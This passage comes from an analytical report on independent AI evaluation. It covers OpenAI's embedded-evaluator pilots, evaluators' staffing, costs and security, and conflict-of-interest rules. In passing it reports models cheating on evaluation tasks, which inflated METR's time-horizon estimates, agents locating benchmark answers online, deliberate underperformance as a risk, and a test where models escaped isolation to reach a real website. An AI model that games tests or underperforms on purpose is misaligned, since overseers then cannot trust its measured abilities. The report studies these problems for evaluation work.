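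OpenAI's pilots have much more staff time than METR's first trials. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time for four months, that is about 24 months of work, compared with three weeks for METR's trial at Anthropic in March. Even so, each pilot covers only part of OpenAI's work. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because models and safeguards change quickly. Apollo plans two reports in all. Anthropic's ongoing arrangement fits this recommendation better, provided METR can keep a team there.

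No arrangement appears to give evaluators a formal say in whether a company continues training a model or releases it. A developer could read a report that disproves one of its safety claims and continue training or release the model anyway. Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee be accountable for responding, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board, and eventually to government if the company still did not address them. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce includes a way to reach the board committee, but mainly for disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions.

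### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Several AI safety researchers think OpenAI's pilots give evaluators much less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said conversations with staff are important because they help evaluators find their blind spots.

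Access to a company's Slack would be useful because evaluators could notice a worrying discussion by chance, as employees can, whereas requesting documents requires some idea of what to ask for. But company messages also contain private information and trade secrets unrelated to safety, which is a reason to restrict access to particular channels or subjects.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

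Both sides are partly right. The pilots give outsiders access to checkpoints, training data and monitoring records that few of them have seen, and Mowshowitz welcomes them as valuable work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily. But a lack of standards is a better explanation for why OpenAI might start cautiously than for why Altman promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's description of its access also supports the critics. The assessment planned for early 2027 will be a better test of whether OpenAI sees the pilots as a first step towards the access Altman promised.

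### Whether employees can speak freely

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how the company controls what evaluators learn from its staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee. Apollo cannot publish information from any discussion with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

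Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week. If Apollo had access to the monitoring records, it could look for a gap and publish what it found. Without access, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that Apollo had an unresolved question, but perhaps not what the question was. The rule helps keep employees' mistakes and office rumour out of reports, but it works much better when evaluators have enough access to check what people tell them.

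Employees also have to be willing to talk. Before the pilots began, OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR, though they denied misconduct. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the dangers of letting AI companies regulate themselves. A company is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and whether OpenAI was justified depends on what the researchers shared and what permission they had.

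The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, even if OpenAI was within its rights. An approved list might help by giving the people on it clear permission to speak. It helps much less for someone off the list who wants to raise a concern about a manager, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI first. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for candid, one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, but its condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators.

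## Can evaluators hire, train and equip themselves fast enough?

Access to a company is of little use to an evaluator with too few people to use it. After METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices, EconoTimes reported Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR is short of both. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that METR is "struggling to build benchmarks fast enough", to respond to all of developers' safety claims, and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request.

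### People and pay

Barnes says the main obstacle is now a shortage of qualified people rather than money. In an interview with Business Insider, relayed by 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), Barnes said METR, which had 35 staff at the time, could raise the funds it needed and would ideally be many times larger. METR had earlier said fundraising was one of the limits on its hiring, because AI companies were raising their pay so quickly.

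METR's finances have improved a lot since then. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, almost nine times what it spent in 2024.

METR also pays very well for a nonprofit. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job advert from around August, lists a salary of $286,000 to $503,000 a year. *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, for people who investigate AI incidents inside companies, lists $402,048 to $578,583. An advert for researchers from around March, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, listed a lower range of $250,000 to $450,000, with possibly much more for exceptional candidates. These are different jobs, so the adverts don't show how fast pay is rising, but they suggest that security investigators are especially hard to find.

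The midpoint of the salary range for evaluation staff is about $395,000. At that salary, $71 million would pay 35 people for about five years, or 180 people for one year, before benefits, computing and other costs. Donors may spread their commitments over several years, but METR could afford to hire many more people than it has.

Evaluation organisations compete with developers for staff because both need people with similar knowledge. To judge a company's argument that a model is safe, an evaluator has to understand how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work. Most people with recent experience in these areas work for developers. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. But a nonprofit cannot offer shares, which can be worth far more than a salary at a fast-growing AI company.

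Some people do move to METR anyway, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently did so. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that developers' employees are well suited to evaluating models. A recruit from a developer brings current knowledge that METR would struggle to teach, but may later have to assess former colleagues' work.

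Embedding staff in AI companies makes the shortage worse. The six people METR placed at Anthropic equal about a sixth of its August headcount. METR also expects to send its incident investigators into a company for up to several weeks, probably with one to four colleagues. If it also had six people at OpenAI and five investigating an incident elsewhere, the three teams would take up 17 people, or almost half of the August staff. METR has probably grown since then, but it also has to run ordinary evaluations and develop new ones.

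### How people learn the work

The recent hires mentioned in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) include researchers from top PhD programmes, infrastructure contractors who became permanent employees, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. Hiring contractors helps because METR has already seen their work and they already know its systems.

People can also enter the field through fellowships and short courses. MATS, for example, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, and ARENA teaches the programming skills used in AI safety research. These programmes can help a good programmer or scientist get a first job at an evaluator, but METR also needs people with much more experience.

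For its cyberforensics job, METR wants someone who has investigated severe security incidents end to end and understands how developers train and deploy frontier models. Few people can have both kinds of experience, because serious incidents involving AI agents are so recent. METR will probably have to hire security investigators and teach them about AI, or hire AI researchers and teach them to investigate. It offers staff a budget for courses and AI safety education, and expects investigators to practise and develop their methods between assignments.

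Newcomers also need supervision. METR wants research managers who can judge work on a range of problems and notice mistakes early. Suppose an evaluator has ten people who can do this, each can train two newcomers at a time, and training takes a year. It could grow to 30 people in the first year. Hiring 100 would leave each experienced person with ten newcomers to supervise, and more mistakes would probably reach published reports.

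A secondment to a developer would teach an evaluator how the company works. Embedded evaluation already does some of this, though cooling-off periods delay evaluators from using that knowledge elsewhere. UK AISI, a government institute, gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and METR now uses it. Shared software makes it easier for people to move between evaluators.

### What it costs to run the tests

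Computing is much easier to buy than expertise. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 test runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

The average cost of running one agent through a benchmark ranged from $13 to more than $450. The most expensive benchmark tests whether agents can use websites. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on it because they estimated that would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

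The software around the model also affected the cost. On the website benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. An evaluator therefore can't estimate its costs from the model's price alone.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, which is a useful starting point for a budget. The table shows how quickly that cost could grow. Each row adds to the one above, and the last row assumes that cost rises in proportion to tokens, the pieces of text that developers charge for.

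| Test plan | Cost of using the models |
|---|---|
| One agent attempts each task once | $800 |
| The agent attempts each task five times | $4,000 |
| The evaluator tests ten agents | $40,000 |
| Tasks need ten times as many tokens | $400,000 |

Five attempts per task is realistic. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well agents work through a computer's command line, gives each agent five attempts at each of its 89 tasks, or 445 in all.

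Evaluators need enough different tasks, as well as repeated runs of each. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that differences in accuracy between agents may be too small for a benchmark to distinguish from chance. For example, if an agent solves 60% of 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so an agent that scores 70% may not be better. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Repeating the same 50 tasks reduces the effect of luck in each attempt, but cannot show how the agent would do on other tasks.

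Longer tasks cost more because the agent takes more steps. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of SWE-bench Multimodal, a benchmark of software problems, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *EarlyEval* proposes predicting early whether an attempt will succeed, so that the evaluator can stop it and save money. This could work well for measuring success rates, but it would be riskier in a search for rare dangerous behaviour, which might appear only near the end of a long attempt.

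Tests of hacking ability can need very large budgets. When UK AISI raised the limit on one such test from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Kapoor and colleagues list a price of $15 per million tokens for text that Claude Opus 4.1 reads. At that price, one attempt using 100 million tokens would cost at least $1,500, and ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost at least $300,000. Discounts for text the model has already processed could reduce this considerably.

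Prices also fall. For example, o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. But evaluators usually need to test the newest models, and they will probably spend much of any saving on longer tasks.

#### What free credits pay for

Model credits can cover nearly all of these costs for one developer's models. OpenAI, for example, gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to evaluate its models. A theft in March 2026 showed how valuable METR's free access is. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 of credits. METR was not paying for these credits, which were worth enough to fund the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard study 15 times.

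Credits from a model developer usually do not cover the computers that agents work on. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut testing time from weeks to hours. Credits do not pay for engineers either, and before the team built its shared software, setting up one benchmark could take one person a week. At the middle of METR's pay range for evaluation staff, that week would cost about $7,600, more than nine times the $800 for running an agent on all eight benchmarks. In long tests with many attempts, however, the model can cost more than the people running it.

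### Why tests wear out

A test becomes saturated, and stops being useful, when models can pass almost all of it. If one model scores 96% and the next scores 98%, the evaluator learns little about how much better the new model is or how much harder a task it could manage.

A benchmark can stop being useful very quickly, even if it includes problems at the level of open research. Open Philanthropy wrote in early 2025 that models had scored less than 2% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI first released it, and that o3 had already reached 25%. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026).

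Tests can also become less useful when their answers are available. A model may have seen the answers in training, or an agent may find them online. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents working on a web research benchmark located the official answers online. Keeping tasks private reduces this risk but makes it harder for other researchers to check whether the tasks are fair.

Replacing a test takes time and expert labour. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. It expected to give most projects between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. It also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning a high score would be strong evidence that the model could cause serious harm. A high score on an easy test may mean very little, even though a low score can reassure an evaluator.

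Long tasks are particularly expensive when the evaluator wants to compare models with people. Suppose a specialist who charges $150 an hour needs 200 hours to complete a task. Timing one specialist would cost $30,000 and take five weeks of full-time work, and the evaluator would have to time several to see how much the time varies.

In its advert for evaluation staff, METR described its time-horizon suite as close to saturation and said it expected to be running a successor on models over the next six to 18 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

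Faster progress also makes the replacement test obsolete sooner. If models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic's do, a test that would have lasted 18 months might last nine, and METR may need that long to build the next one. METR could respond by starting several tests at once, but it would need more of the skilled staff it already has trouble finding.

### How a weak setup understates ability

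Even with a difficult test, an evaluator can underestimate a model if the "harness" is poor. The harness is the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of earlier steps and try again after a mistake. If the harness loses important information halfway through a long task, the model may fail at something it could otherwise do.

The playbook for outside evaluators that OpenAI published in May 2026, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, recommends choosing the setup according to the claim the evaluator wants to test:

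- To find out what a model can do at its best, the evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and a generous budget.
- To compare models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, with a shared harness or a standard set of them.
- To test safeguards, it should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount with a defined budget.

OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-5.5 performed better in the company's own hacking tests with a harness that used compaction, which condenses the record of a long task while keeping the information the model still needs. An evaluator without compaction would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

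Independent evidence supports OpenAI's general point. Kapoor and colleagues compared harnesses built for a specific benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on one about fixing software. They also found that agents had run into an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks.

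A larger computing budget doesn't always improve a model's results, though. Kapoor and colleagues found that making a model reason for longer left its accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. An evaluator may have to try several setups to find the best one, and each takes staff time as well as computing.

OpenAI recommends describing a result as a lower bound when the model's performance is still improving at the largest budget an evaluator can afford. This is good advice, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release usually needs an upper bound. The less an evaluator can spend, the further its lower bound may fall below what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

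#### Checking whether a score means anything

OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for five problems that can distort a score: cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. It recommends reviewing samples of the model's work every time and explaining how any problems affected the result.

These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. After people reviewed the model's work and removed successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about six. METR had even more trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

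Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their evaluation when they discovered that the official agent for a customer service benchmark contained examples from the benchmark itself. They discarded the agent's results. They found the error by using a language model to search the records of what the agents had done. Such tools let a small team check far more records than it could read, but somebody still has to confirm that the problems they find are real.

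#### Where OpenAI's interest matters

OpenAI is advising the organisations that test its own models, and its interests vary with the kind of test. Its advice to use strong harnesses is fairly credible for tests of dangerous abilities, because following it would tend to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous. Its advice to remove successes due to cheating is sound, but following it also lowers estimates of what the models can do. OpenAI also warns, correctly, that tests of safeguards can exaggerate a danger if the tester's budget is too large, but it benefits if evaluators assume that attackers have fewer resources than they really do.

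The conflict is clearest in OpenAI's recommendations about Codex, its own agent. OpenAI asks evaluators to use Codex for at least a baseline test of its models, which makes sense because many customers use the models that way. It also suggests using Codex's open-source command-line version as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models. A harness developed for OpenAI's models may suit them better than it suits Claude or Gemini, so evaluators would benefit from repeating at least some comparisons with a harness from another source.

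Small evaluators may also struggle to report everything the playbook calls for. A developer could use a missing detail to dismiss an unwelcome finding, and an evaluator with five staff is more likely to leave something out than one with 50.

The playbook does not cover how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave. OpenAI says this needs more work, because a harness that supports longer tasks may also change the kinds of misbehaviour evaluators must look for. Several of the embedded pilots concern this question, so evaluators will have to develop much of the method as they go.

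### Keeping secrets and containing tests

An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets that criminals, foreign governments and the developers' competitors would want. Protecting those secrets is a lot of work for an organisation of a few dozen people, as METR's confidentiality system shows.

METR gives unreleased models animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", and staff use them even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can send it prompts or see its answers, and METR makes a secret copy of its evaluation code for each evaluation. METR labels documents and Slack channels to show how confidential their contents are.

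New METR employees have individual training in which a colleague asks awkward questions and they practise answering without giving anything away. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks. A meeting title displayed outside a room or a bet on a public prediction market could reveal a project. Even telling someone that METR does not have access to a model can help them work out which models it does have access to. METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong.

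METR's technical controls are closer to a bank's than to a typical small nonprofit's. Staff log in with physical security keys or similar devices, and most services accept only approved computers. Software collects activity logs and looks for suspicious behaviour. Outside experts advise METR, and it has security tests and audits at least once a year. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls at one point in time.

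Much of this work costs nearly as much for ten employees as for 100, so it takes a larger share of a small evaluator's budget. The work also makes staff less flexible. If four people at a 35-person organisation are testing an unreleased model, the other 31 cannot look at its answers to help with a difficult problem or check for mistakes.

METR's controls did not prevent two incidents in 2026. The first was the theft of credits in March, weeks after METR published its account of the system. In May, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. It called the incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

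Evaluators also have to protect the outside world from their tests, because a containment failure can harm others and reduce the time available for testing. In July 2026 a configuration mistake at one of OpenAI's outside cyber evaluators let models reach the public internet during a test meant to be isolated, and a real website was affected. OpenAI (2026) said the evaluator had paused these evaluations and begun to fix the problem. UK AISI had a separate incident that month and also stopped the related tests.

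OpenAI responded by planning to review how it agrees the scope of risky tests and what it expects of evaluators on isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop. Stricter requirements are reasonable, since cyber evaluators often test models with some safeguards switched off. But a small evaluator may need an infrastructure specialist and someone to watch the tests as they run before a developer will let it start. Shared testing environments could spread this cost, though a mistake in one would then affect several evaluators.

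### How quickly money can help

An evaluator with money can rent computing power within days if it can get access to the model. It can buy secure laptops and monitoring software within weeks, although certification and staff training take longer. Computing power and equipment are probably the easiest parts of an evaluator's capacity for a new funder to increase.

Building new tests takes longer. METR already has experienced researchers, testing software and substantial funding, yet it expected its next time-horizon suite to take six to 18 months. More money could pay for more tasks and more specialists to attempt them, but someone would still have to check that the tasks measure the right ability and contain no loopholes.

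Training large numbers of experienced staff will take years. A well-funded evaluator can hire them immediately from a developer or another evaluator, but hiring from another evaluator just moves the shortage there. Accenture and Anthropic's planned investment could have this effect at first, because it will probably increase demand for staff faster than universities and training programmes can supply them.

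AI may make existing staff more productive. METR wants its investigators to build AI tools that sort through incident records, because one incident can involve tens of thousands of actions, too many to read by hand. METR and Redwood had difficulties with unreliable AI agents during the Hugging Face investigation, which suggests that experienced people will still have to check the results. An evaluator that wants more experienced people in 2028 needs to hire and train beginners now, with funding that lasts long enough to keep them.

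## Does dependence on a few developers bias evaluators?

An evaluator that wants to keep trained staff for years also has to keep a working relationship with the few companies whose models it tests. Nobody has measured whether this makes evaluators more lenient, and the evidence from known cases is mixed. The rules evaluators have adopted address payment much better than the risk of losing access.

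Dependence on a few developers could change an evaluator's findings without any dishonesty, because evaluations require so much judgement. For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating, and METR published all of them. An evaluator that had to pick one could have defended any of them, and might have favoured the one its client would like without noticing.

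### How each kind of dependence could change a finding

A fixed fee can limit what an evaluator looks into, because it covers only an agreed list of tests. If something odd turns up that isn't on the list, the evaluator loses money by following it up, so it may publish a report that is accurate but recommends further work and leaves the problem unexamined.

Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour" to protect them. An evaluator worried about not being invited back may raise a problem privately and leave it out of the report once the company promises to fix it.

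Developers could also bias the field as a whole by choosing which evaluators get access, even if no evaluator changes its behaviour. If a developer tries ten evaluators and invites back the five it found easiest to work with, the next round of reports will probably be milder. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that a company cannot narrow them when the findings become awkward. The company could still decline to invite the evaluator back for the next review.

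Evaluators can also have personal ties to developers. Evaluation organisations and developers recruit from the same small group of people, so many evaluators may one day apply to a developer. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic might accept its researchers' explanation of a strange result too readily. Evaluators who used to work for a developer can also be too sympathetic to their old colleagues, though some leave with a grievance and may be harsher.

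Donors who own shares in a developer can influence an evaluator without mentioning those shares. Foundations fund work they find sensible, and evaluators learn what kind of proposal succeeds. Because a few sources supply most of the field's money, one funder's preferences can shape what several evaluators study. These preferences probably affect the choice of subject more than the result of a particular test. Many of these donors give because they are worried about AI, so they are unlikely to want reassuring results.

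A developer's review of a draft can bias the report even if every correction is accurate. Suppose a draft contains five errors that make the company look bad and five that make it look good. The company's staff will quickly point out the damaging ones and may not look for the others. The published report would then have fewer errors than the draft, but all the remaining ones would favour the company. Redactions can make this worse by removing what readers need to spot the errors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment.

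### What the evaluators' own rules cover

METR guards against bias mainly by refusing money from AI companies and their employees. For other ties, its conflict-of-interest policy requires staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person with the conflict contributed to the assessment. Staff then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading those details. If so, METR tries to remove the conflict, and it discloses any that remain in its reports.

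This test can cover ties that a fixed list would miss, such as a friendship or an informal conversation about a job. But METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think. METR uses free tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would make much of its other work more expensive. Relying on them is arguably a mild form of the operational dependence that Anthropic's criteria rule out.

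Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research. It does not take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation has to stay out of its evaluation.

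Transluce accepts more kinds of money than METR but discloses more about them. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, allows it to take funding from developers and their employees as long as it publishes their share of its revenue. In 2025, Anthropic employees gave 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees gave 6%, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce must also disclose any paid evaluations, and had carried out none by November.

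If Transluce had followed METR's ban on donations from AI developers' employees, it would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and it received more than five times as much from employees of a rival developer as from OpenAI's employees. If these donations influence the assessment at all, they may make it harsher.

As an organisation, Transluce does not hold shares in AI developers, whereas Epoch AI invests part of its reserves in AI shares. Transluce's staff must report potential conflicts of interest when they evaluate a particular system. Transluce excludes from the evaluation anyone who works for the system's developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent.

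AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluation, dates from December 2025 and comes with a checklist. Evaluators had a large part in creating it. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. Three of the standard's requirements bear directly on conflicts of interest:

- Section 2.2 requires that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
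- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy.
- Section 2.4 requires it to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

The Forum's September letter on embedded evaluators adds conditions for the companies. The table combines the two documents and shows how each set of rules addresses the five kinds of dependence. A dash means that none of the rules described above applies.

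| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No company money, but free tokens | Market-rate fees that do not depend on results | Fees allowed with disclosure | AEF-1: no financial control by the developer. Letter: no pay that depends on findings |
| Renewal of access | – | – | – | Letter: companies should not retaliate |
| Future jobs | Reasonable-person test | Exclusion for a financial interest | Exclusion of current employees; staff report other conflicts | AEF-1: disclosure, with a specific question about current jobs |
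| Donors' shares | No gifts from developers' employees; investors may give | No separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Publishes employees' share of revenue, but not investors' | AEF-1: general duty to disclose conflicts |
| Review of reports | Discloses redactions and whether they matter | No work that would misrepresent its research | No funding that gives editorial control | Letter: full editorial control and narrow redactions |

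An evaluator can refuse money on its own, but guaranteed access requires either a promise from the developer, which the Forum requests in its letter, or a law.

### Apollo's case for being paid

Apollo thinks evaluators should receive fair pay, as assessors in larger, well-established industries do. It generally asks clients to pay market value for its work, until the field has developed enough that other mechanisms may be promising.

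There is a good practical case for evaluators charging developers. Fees can grow with demand for evaluations, whereas an unpaid evaluator spends charitable money on work for some of the world's richest companies. A contract at a normal price also sets out what each side owes the other. A favour, such as free access or credits, may leave an evaluator more grateful and less sure what the company expects.

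However, even when an evaluator's fee does not depend on its findings, its future work can still depend on staying on good terms with the developer. Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, for example. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. None of that money was formally conditional on a clean audit opinion, but Andersen had a lot of business to lose by upsetting Enron. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

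Apollo's ban on separate grants and investments from clients helps to prevent this, but it does not mention sales. Apollo wrote the rule before it began selling monitoring software. If OpenAI bought that software for its own agents, Apollo would have a second source of income from a company it assesses, apparently without breaking its rule. Apollo could refuse such sales, or at least publish how much of its revenue comes from each developer.

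METR avoids depending on developers' fees by taking none, but this makes it more dependent on donors. Neither charging fees nor relying on donors stops a developer from choosing a different evaluator next time. The main complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is that companies choose their own evaluators. Changing who pays for evaluations would help most if it also took that choice away from developers.

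### Bak-Coleman's two critiques

Bak-Coleman's first critique, from 28 November 2026, is about the people and money behind the AI Evaluator Forum's members. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create or support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, heads the Forum member Guidelight, and previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR receives money from Longview's pooled funds.

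Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar ties to them. He anticipates the objection that some donors have put their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that his argument is about whether the public can trust the structure, not about anyone's intentions. He also applies METR's reasonable-person test to the whole network.

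This is a fair use of METR's test, because an independent evaluator's value depends largely on public trust. But a former advisory role is a much weaker tie than a grant that pays half of an organisation's salaries, and the critique does not show that any tie changed a result. A rule against hiring anyone who has worked for a developer or an AI charity would also exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

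People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied on 3 December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. He objected that the standard is about 19 pages long but doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of its 39 references cite its authors' own work. He then made five specific criticisms.

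#### Past and future employment

The AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. It therefore misses staff who recently left or consulted for such a company, or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gives an example of each. An evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. A consultant who had contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

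The checklist's wording supports this criticism, although section 2.4 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which would seem to cover a pending job. The question about simultaneous employment was too narrow to cover METR's case, because METR could correctly answer "no". But METR still disclosed the job talks to readers in the disclosures section of its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them.

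The *Frontier Risk Report* is a better example of the gap, because Bak-Coleman found no mention of the former OpenAI employee's recent job in its AEF-1 checklist. The Forum could fix this easily by adding a question about the previous four years. Evaluators could still hire people from developers, since the PNAS rule only requires disclosure.

#### Control by a competitor

Section 2.2 bars the company that supplied the model from controlling the evaluator, but does not bar that company's rivals. In principle, Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares the rival held, but would not prohibit the arrangement.

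Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and does not assume that Anthropic still holds its stake.

He is right that section 2.2 leaves this gap. The Forum's later letter is stricter because it opposes ownership or governance of evaluators by any frontier AI company, though it might still allow a minority investment. The investment could give Goodfire a reason to judge OpenAI harshly, while The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire suggests a reason to be lenient. Readers would need to know about both. Medical guideline panels let a member with ties to a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

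#### Family, friends and colleagues

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about personal relationships. He imagines an evaluator who once co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares, and now assesses the company. The standard's provision on relatives' shares covers spouses and dependents, so it usually wouldn't apply to an adult sister.

The general duty to disclose conflicts could still apply, but the evaluator would have to decide that the relationship was relevant. METR's reasonable-person test would clearly cover this example. A question about close relatives would be easy to add to the checklist. Friends and colleagues are harder to define, and in such a small field many evaluators will know someone at each developer, so a rule excluding every evaluator with such a connection would be impractical.

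#### Future access

Bak-Coleman's fourth criticism is that AEF-1 cannot prevent the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. This is his most important point, because no evaluator's own rules can prevent that influence either. Almost all evaluators hope to work with the developer again, so readers would learn very little from seeing this disclosed on a checklist. Long agreements that a developer cannot easily cancel would do more to solve the problem.

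#### Donors' shares

The last criticism is that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.4's general requirement could cover a stake the evaluator knows about. But an evaluator may not know what its donors own, especially if they give through a pooled fund.

The organisations' own rules have a similar gap. METR cannot accept a $100 gift from an Anthropic engineer, but it can accept money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is backed by Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic. Tallinn's investment is public, but other donors' investments may not be. Evaluators could ask every major donor to declare significant holdings in AI companies, and publish the answers.

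Most of these criticisms identify real omissions, and the Forum has had only two days to respond. Bak-Coleman overstates his evidence when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". His examples show ties that readers should know about, but they do not show that those ties changed any findings.

### Effective altruism and the choice of risks

Some critics object more to evaluators' links with effective altruism than to their links with developers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and several of its largest funders consider catastrophic AI risk a priority. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank", says the movement's money has helped many of the Forum's members grow.

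The charge has also come up inside government. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute. The staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, was appointed the following month.

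This criticism implies a different bias from the one that dependence on developers would produce. An evaluator who expects AI to cause a catastrophe is more likely to exaggerate a danger than to overlook it. Exaggeration could also help developers, because a warning that a model is extraordinarily capable can be good publicity, and attention to future disasters may distract from harms that products already cause.

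The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises the second concern, warning that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people. The Center belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so this concern does not come only from outsiders. Bak-Coleman names the Center as an exception to the network he describes.

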